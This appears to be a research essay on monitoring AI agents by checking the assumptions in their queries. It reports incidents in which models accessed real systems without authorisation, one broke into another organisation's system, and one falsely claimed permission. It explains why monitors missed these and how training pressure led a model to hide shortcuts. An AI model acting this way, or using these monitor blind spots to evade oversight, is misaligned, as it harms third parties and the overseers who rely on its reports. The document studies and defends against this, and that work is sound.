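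Checking whether Opus 4.7 thought the target was real or simulated would have missed its mistake, which was about permission. When asked, it said the target was a real company 89% of the time, but it wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, because the site was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Researchers tested this by replaying the moment with different clues. An official record showing that the business had existed for years hardly changed how often the model engaged with the site (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, most of it harmless reading, and a direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely.

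### Whether any query gave warning

No person took part in these runs after they began, so the models could not ask anyone clarifying questions. Their queries were lookups, searches and commands, some of which could have warned an observer.

The research model's tests are the clearest example. An agent that really has no internet access has little reason to investigate whether the internet is real. The tests ended more than 100 actions before the model broke into another organisation's system, so someone who had seen them would have had time to step in. The early version of Opus 4.6 gave a different kind of warning when it used a command to give up after accidentally making its target unreachable. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software, and the model tried seven more times during the run. Someone still has to receive repeated requests like these, even though they need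 almost no interpretation.

Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically, and Opus 4.7 almost never questioned whether it had permission, so an observer would have had to rely on the addresses the two models looked up. Any successful lookup of a public internet address contradicted the statement that the model had no internet access. Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions before it settled on its plan, which would have given an automatic check enough time to catch the contradiction, though perhaps not a person.

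Anthropic later used roughly this check to look for other incidents. A program first scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which required no assumptions about what the models believed. It passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, which reviewed them and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The monitor did need the right reference to compare the lookups with. If it had relied on the prompt for its facts, it would have marked "there is no internet access" as true, because the prompt included that claim. The network log would have shown that the claim was false. Comparing addresses with the access an agent is supposed to have would not always work either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on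 the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so its connections alone would have looked normal.

Nobody ran a query monitor during these exercises, though, and hindsight makes the warnings easier to spot.

### What existing monitors read

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session after it ends. It reads the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, looks for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI says the monitor sees everything the agent saw and staff review the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

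This monitor has the information it would need to check an agent's assumptions, but it is meant to judge conduct, and an agent with a false belief may think it is doing exactly what its user wants. Asking "Which of the two staging databases should I migrate first?" breaks no rule, even if there aren't two staging databases. A review after the session can also come too late, as it would have for the PocketOS agent, which wiped its company's database in nine seconds.

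Anthropic tested some of its monitors on the recorded incidents, and the results are relevant to choosing a query monitor's inputs. One monitor that reviews sessions afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and kept the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%.

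Monitors should still read an agent's reasoning. The same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written in its reasoning that it was doing harm. A cautious developer would run the monitor twice on each record, once with the reasoning and once without, and treat a large difference between the verdicts as a warning. This would roughly double the cost, and Anthropic has not reported testing it.

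The company also tested a monitor from Claude Code that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks this was partly because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise and the monitor had instructions not to block those. Because the monitor started from the same assumption as the agent, it could not detect that the assumption was wrong.

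### A monitor that checks assumptions

A monitor for false beliefs would do automatically what the engineer did by hand with the staging query. It could work in four steps.

A model extracts each query's non-trivial assumptions, including the values in tool lookups. Its input should include enough of the record to interpret the query, but not the agent's reasoning, which might bias the model toward treating the assumptions as sound.

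A program finds the record that would show whether each assumption is true, and a model compares the two and labels the assumption the way the engineer did. The program also notes where the assumption first appeared, because if a false assumption came from the user, the user should be told.

The monitor scores each query by its expected loss, *p* × *L*. It estimates *p*, the probability that the agent holds a false belief and will act on it, and *L*, the harm that would result. An odd lookup that could wait in a test system needs immediate attention if it comes just before a deletion.

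**Escalate.** If an interruption costs *C*, it is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

The queries and numbers below are invented, with costs in hours of staff time.

| Query | Result of the comparison | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which of the two staging databases should I migrate first?" | False: there is one | 0.6 | 40 | 24 |
| "Can I delete the old backup now?" | False: the only backup is last night's | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
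| Tool lookup: order 7719 | Unverifiable: the number appears nowhere earlier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Web search: "database migration checklist" | Nothing to check | 0 | – | 0 |

If investigating an alert takes a person half an hour, the first two queries justify an interruption, but not the lookup. The monitor might still log the lookup, because an invented order number could matter more if the agent later uses it to issue a refund.

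The scoring is the least reliable part, because nobody has measured how often an agent that assumes something false goes on to act on it. *p* would therefore start as a guess, which a company could improve by recording what happened after each alert. The monitor would also need its list of beliefs to report even when they are true, including the belief that the agent is taking a test. When Anthropic recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation, the model treated its surroundings as fake in some way in every run with severely harmful actions. The model was right, but an agent that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real is worth watching whether or not its belief is true.

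### How many alerts would be right

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts, which waste people's time, if false beliefs are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 1,000 queries and 20 of them rest on a false belief. The monitor catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. It then raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 16 / 114, or about 14%.

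In general, if *r* is the share of queries that rest on a false belief, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *r* × *d* / [*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*].

The next table keeps the 20 false beliefs and the 80% detection rate, and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 16 | 235 | 6% |
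| 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 16 | 1 | 94% |

The first row is plausible, because even the best set-up that Wang and colleagues tried on artificial questions wrongly rejected 24% of true presuppositions. Catching more of the false beliefs would help much less than reducing false alarms. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a monitor that caught all 20 false beliefs would have a precision of only 17%.

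Queries also tend to contain several assumptions, and each one can cause a false alarm. If the monitor checks three assumptions per query and wrongly rejects 1% of the true ones, it will flag about 3% of sound queries, and precision will fall from 62% to about 35%. This is another reason to drop trivial assumptions before checking the rest.

A company could also run the monitor only on queries where false beliefs are more likely, such as those right after an error. If 100 of the 1,000 queries rested on a false belief instead of 20, the monitor with 10% false alarms would have a precision of 47%. However, it would miss false beliefs in other queries, and no one has measured how much more common false beliefs are after errors.

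Low precision may be acceptable when the stakes are high. At 14% precision, ignoring an alert about a deletion that could lose 200 hours of work carries an expected loss of 28 hours, far more than the half hour needed to check it. But this calculation assumes that people check each alert carefully, and they may stop doing so when they see six false alerts for every correct one.

### Pooling the queries from one episode

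An agent that wrongly believes in a second staging database will probably refer to it more than once. It might ask which database to migrate first, look up the size of "staging-2" and search for its backup schedule. A monitor can therefore wait until several queries from the same episode point to the same false assumption before flagging it.

Suppose each episode has five queries that depend on the assumption, and the monitor raises an alert only if it flags at least three of them. If *p* is now the chance of flagging any one query, and the errors are independent, the chance of an alert is

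10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

When the agent has a false belief, *p* is 0.8 and the monitor raises an alert 94% of the time. When it doesn't, *p* is 0.1 and the monitor raises an alert 0.9% of the time. In 1,000 episodes, 20 of which involve a false belief, the monitor would raise about 19 correct alerts and 8 false ones. Precision rises from 14% to 69%, although the monitor is no better at judging a single query.

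The monitor's errors probably won't be independent, though. If its list of databases is out of date, it will wrongly reject all five queries. Suppose this happens in 5% of the sound episodes, and other errors bring the overall false-alarm rate to 10%. The monitor now raises about 50 false alerts instead of 8, and precision drops to 27%. If every error were shared across all five queries, reading five would be no better than reading one.

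The agent's queries may not be independent evidence either. If the agent writes "staging-2" in its plan and copies the name into five lookups, the lookups add little evidence beyond the plan itself. Running the agent again may not help. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four runs all mistook the same real company for the fictional target, so a reviewer who treated their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

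The monitor's misses can also be correlated, because an agent whose careful wording hides its mistake in the first query may well hide it in the other four. Pooling works best when the queries are of different kinds and the monitor checks them against different records. For example, it could check a question to the user against the hosting list and a disk-space estimate against the server's own figures. Waiting for three flagged queries also takes time, so one should be enough for the monitor to act when the agent is about to do something irreversible.

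### Correct, pause or refer

The easiest response to an alert is to correct the agent's mistake by telling it the relevant fact. This suits cases where the record is clear and the work is easy to undo. Even if the alert is false, the correction does little harm if the message cites the record ("the hosting provider lists one staging database, staging-main") and the agent can check it. Telling the agent only "you are wrong about the databases" might lead it to abandon a correct belief.

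When an agent is about to do something it can't undo, the monitor should pause it before correcting it. The Mythos 5 replays show why the pause should come first. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the next harmful step.

| Turns between the reminder and the step | Share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
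|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect within three of the model's own turns. A correction should therefore come immediately before the action it is meant to prevent, not just at the start of a long task. The replays started from runs that had already gone far wrong, so an agent that has only just made a mistake may be easier to correct.

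A person should take over when the records don't settle the matter, when the false belief came from the user, or when the question is about permission. In a simple version of this, Claude Code's monitor gives the agent the reason for each blocked action and lets it try something else, but prompts the user after three blocks in a row. Asking the agent itself would have been risky with Opus 4.7, because 75% of its answers to a direct question falsely stated that it had permission. It corrected this only when researchers asked who had granted the permission. A monitor that questions an agent should therefore ask for the source of its belief straight away.

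It may also help to give agents a way to stop, because an agent without one has a reason to reinterpret whatever it finds as part of the job. In one replay, researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

### When a correction doesn't take

An agent may accept a correction and still work from its old assumption. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in dialogues about writing, planning and coding, where the user's first request was ambiguous and a later message clarified it. In the introductory example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes that the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch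 failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still sounds like a presentation to the board.

The experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly on 290 tasks. Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous request came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first. Flash fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. The models had the same information in both cases, so forgetting a long conversation isn't a good explanation, but part of the effect may come from models giving more weight to whatever they read last.

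The researchers scored how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in the final answer. Coding did worst, with an average of 0.256, about twice the 0.125 for writing. When a wrong assumption affects how a program's parts connect, a small edit won't remove it, whereas a wrong assumption about a memo affects its tone, which is fairly easy to change. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but changed their work accordingly only 86.4% of the time. An agent that replies "You're right, there is only one staging database" may therefore still have the second one in its migration script.

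In a small test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the old interpretation. Keeping a summary of the conversation, or having the model write down a single agreed version of the task, raised the success rate somewhat but left more traces of the old interpretation than keeping the full text did. In 62.5% of cases, the summaries presented an open question as settled.

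These models are old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked all the answers, including its own. Lin and colleagues also tested conversations, not agents with tools, and they present the fresh start as a check on their explanation rather than a cure. The results still suggest a better way to word a correction. Instead of "there is only one staging database", the monitor could write "There is one staging database, staging-main. Discard your migration plan and write a new one." It could then compare the new plan with the record and ignore any claim by the agent that it has understood.

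When an agent's record grows too long, software often replaces it with a summary so that the agent can continue. In the Mythos 5 run, the share of the model's answers that acknowledged real-world harm fell abruptly to almost zero after the first summary, then jumped back to about 40% after the second. A correction could disappear in the same way, so the monitor should repeat it after every summary.

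### Rewarding agents for harmless-looking questions

A developer whose agents set off too many alerts may be tempted to train them to set off fewer. If the training rewards questions that pass the monitor, an agent can earn the reward by checking the list of databases before it asks, or by keeping its false belief and asking a question that doesn't reveal it, such as "What order would you recommend for the migration?" The second way is probably easier to learn.

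*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

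The problem grew during training even though the model mentioned shortcuts less often. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's safety report showing that features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty on reasoning probably caused the decline in mentions. The affected run was small and did not produce a released model.

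This result concerns reasoning, and nobody seems to have tried the same thing with questions. Questions might prove more reliable, since an agent that needs an answer has to ask for it somehow, whereas it can leave a remark out of its reasoning without losing anything. They might also prove less reliable, since a small change of wording removes the presupposition from "which of the two staging databases", and the reworded question may get an equally useful answer.

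Training that discourages questions can leave a query monitor with less evidence, even when no one is thinking about monitors. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that staff found more usable. The released version's training penalized unnecessary clarifying questions and left out some exercises designed to teach the model when to stop. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct. It doesn't blame the penalty on questions, but the two versions differed in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the effects.

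Developers can guard against this by keeping the monitor's alerts out of the training reward. They can still use the alerts to find and fix faults, such as a misleading configuration file. But repeatedly choosing the model version with the fewest alerts creates much the same pressure as training on them. A second monitor, whose results nobody uses to choose or train models, would give some protection. Developers could also give each new version the same planted beliefs and compare the results. If the raters' hit rate falls while the agents still act on the planted beliefs as often as before, the questions have become less revealing and the agents are no better informed.
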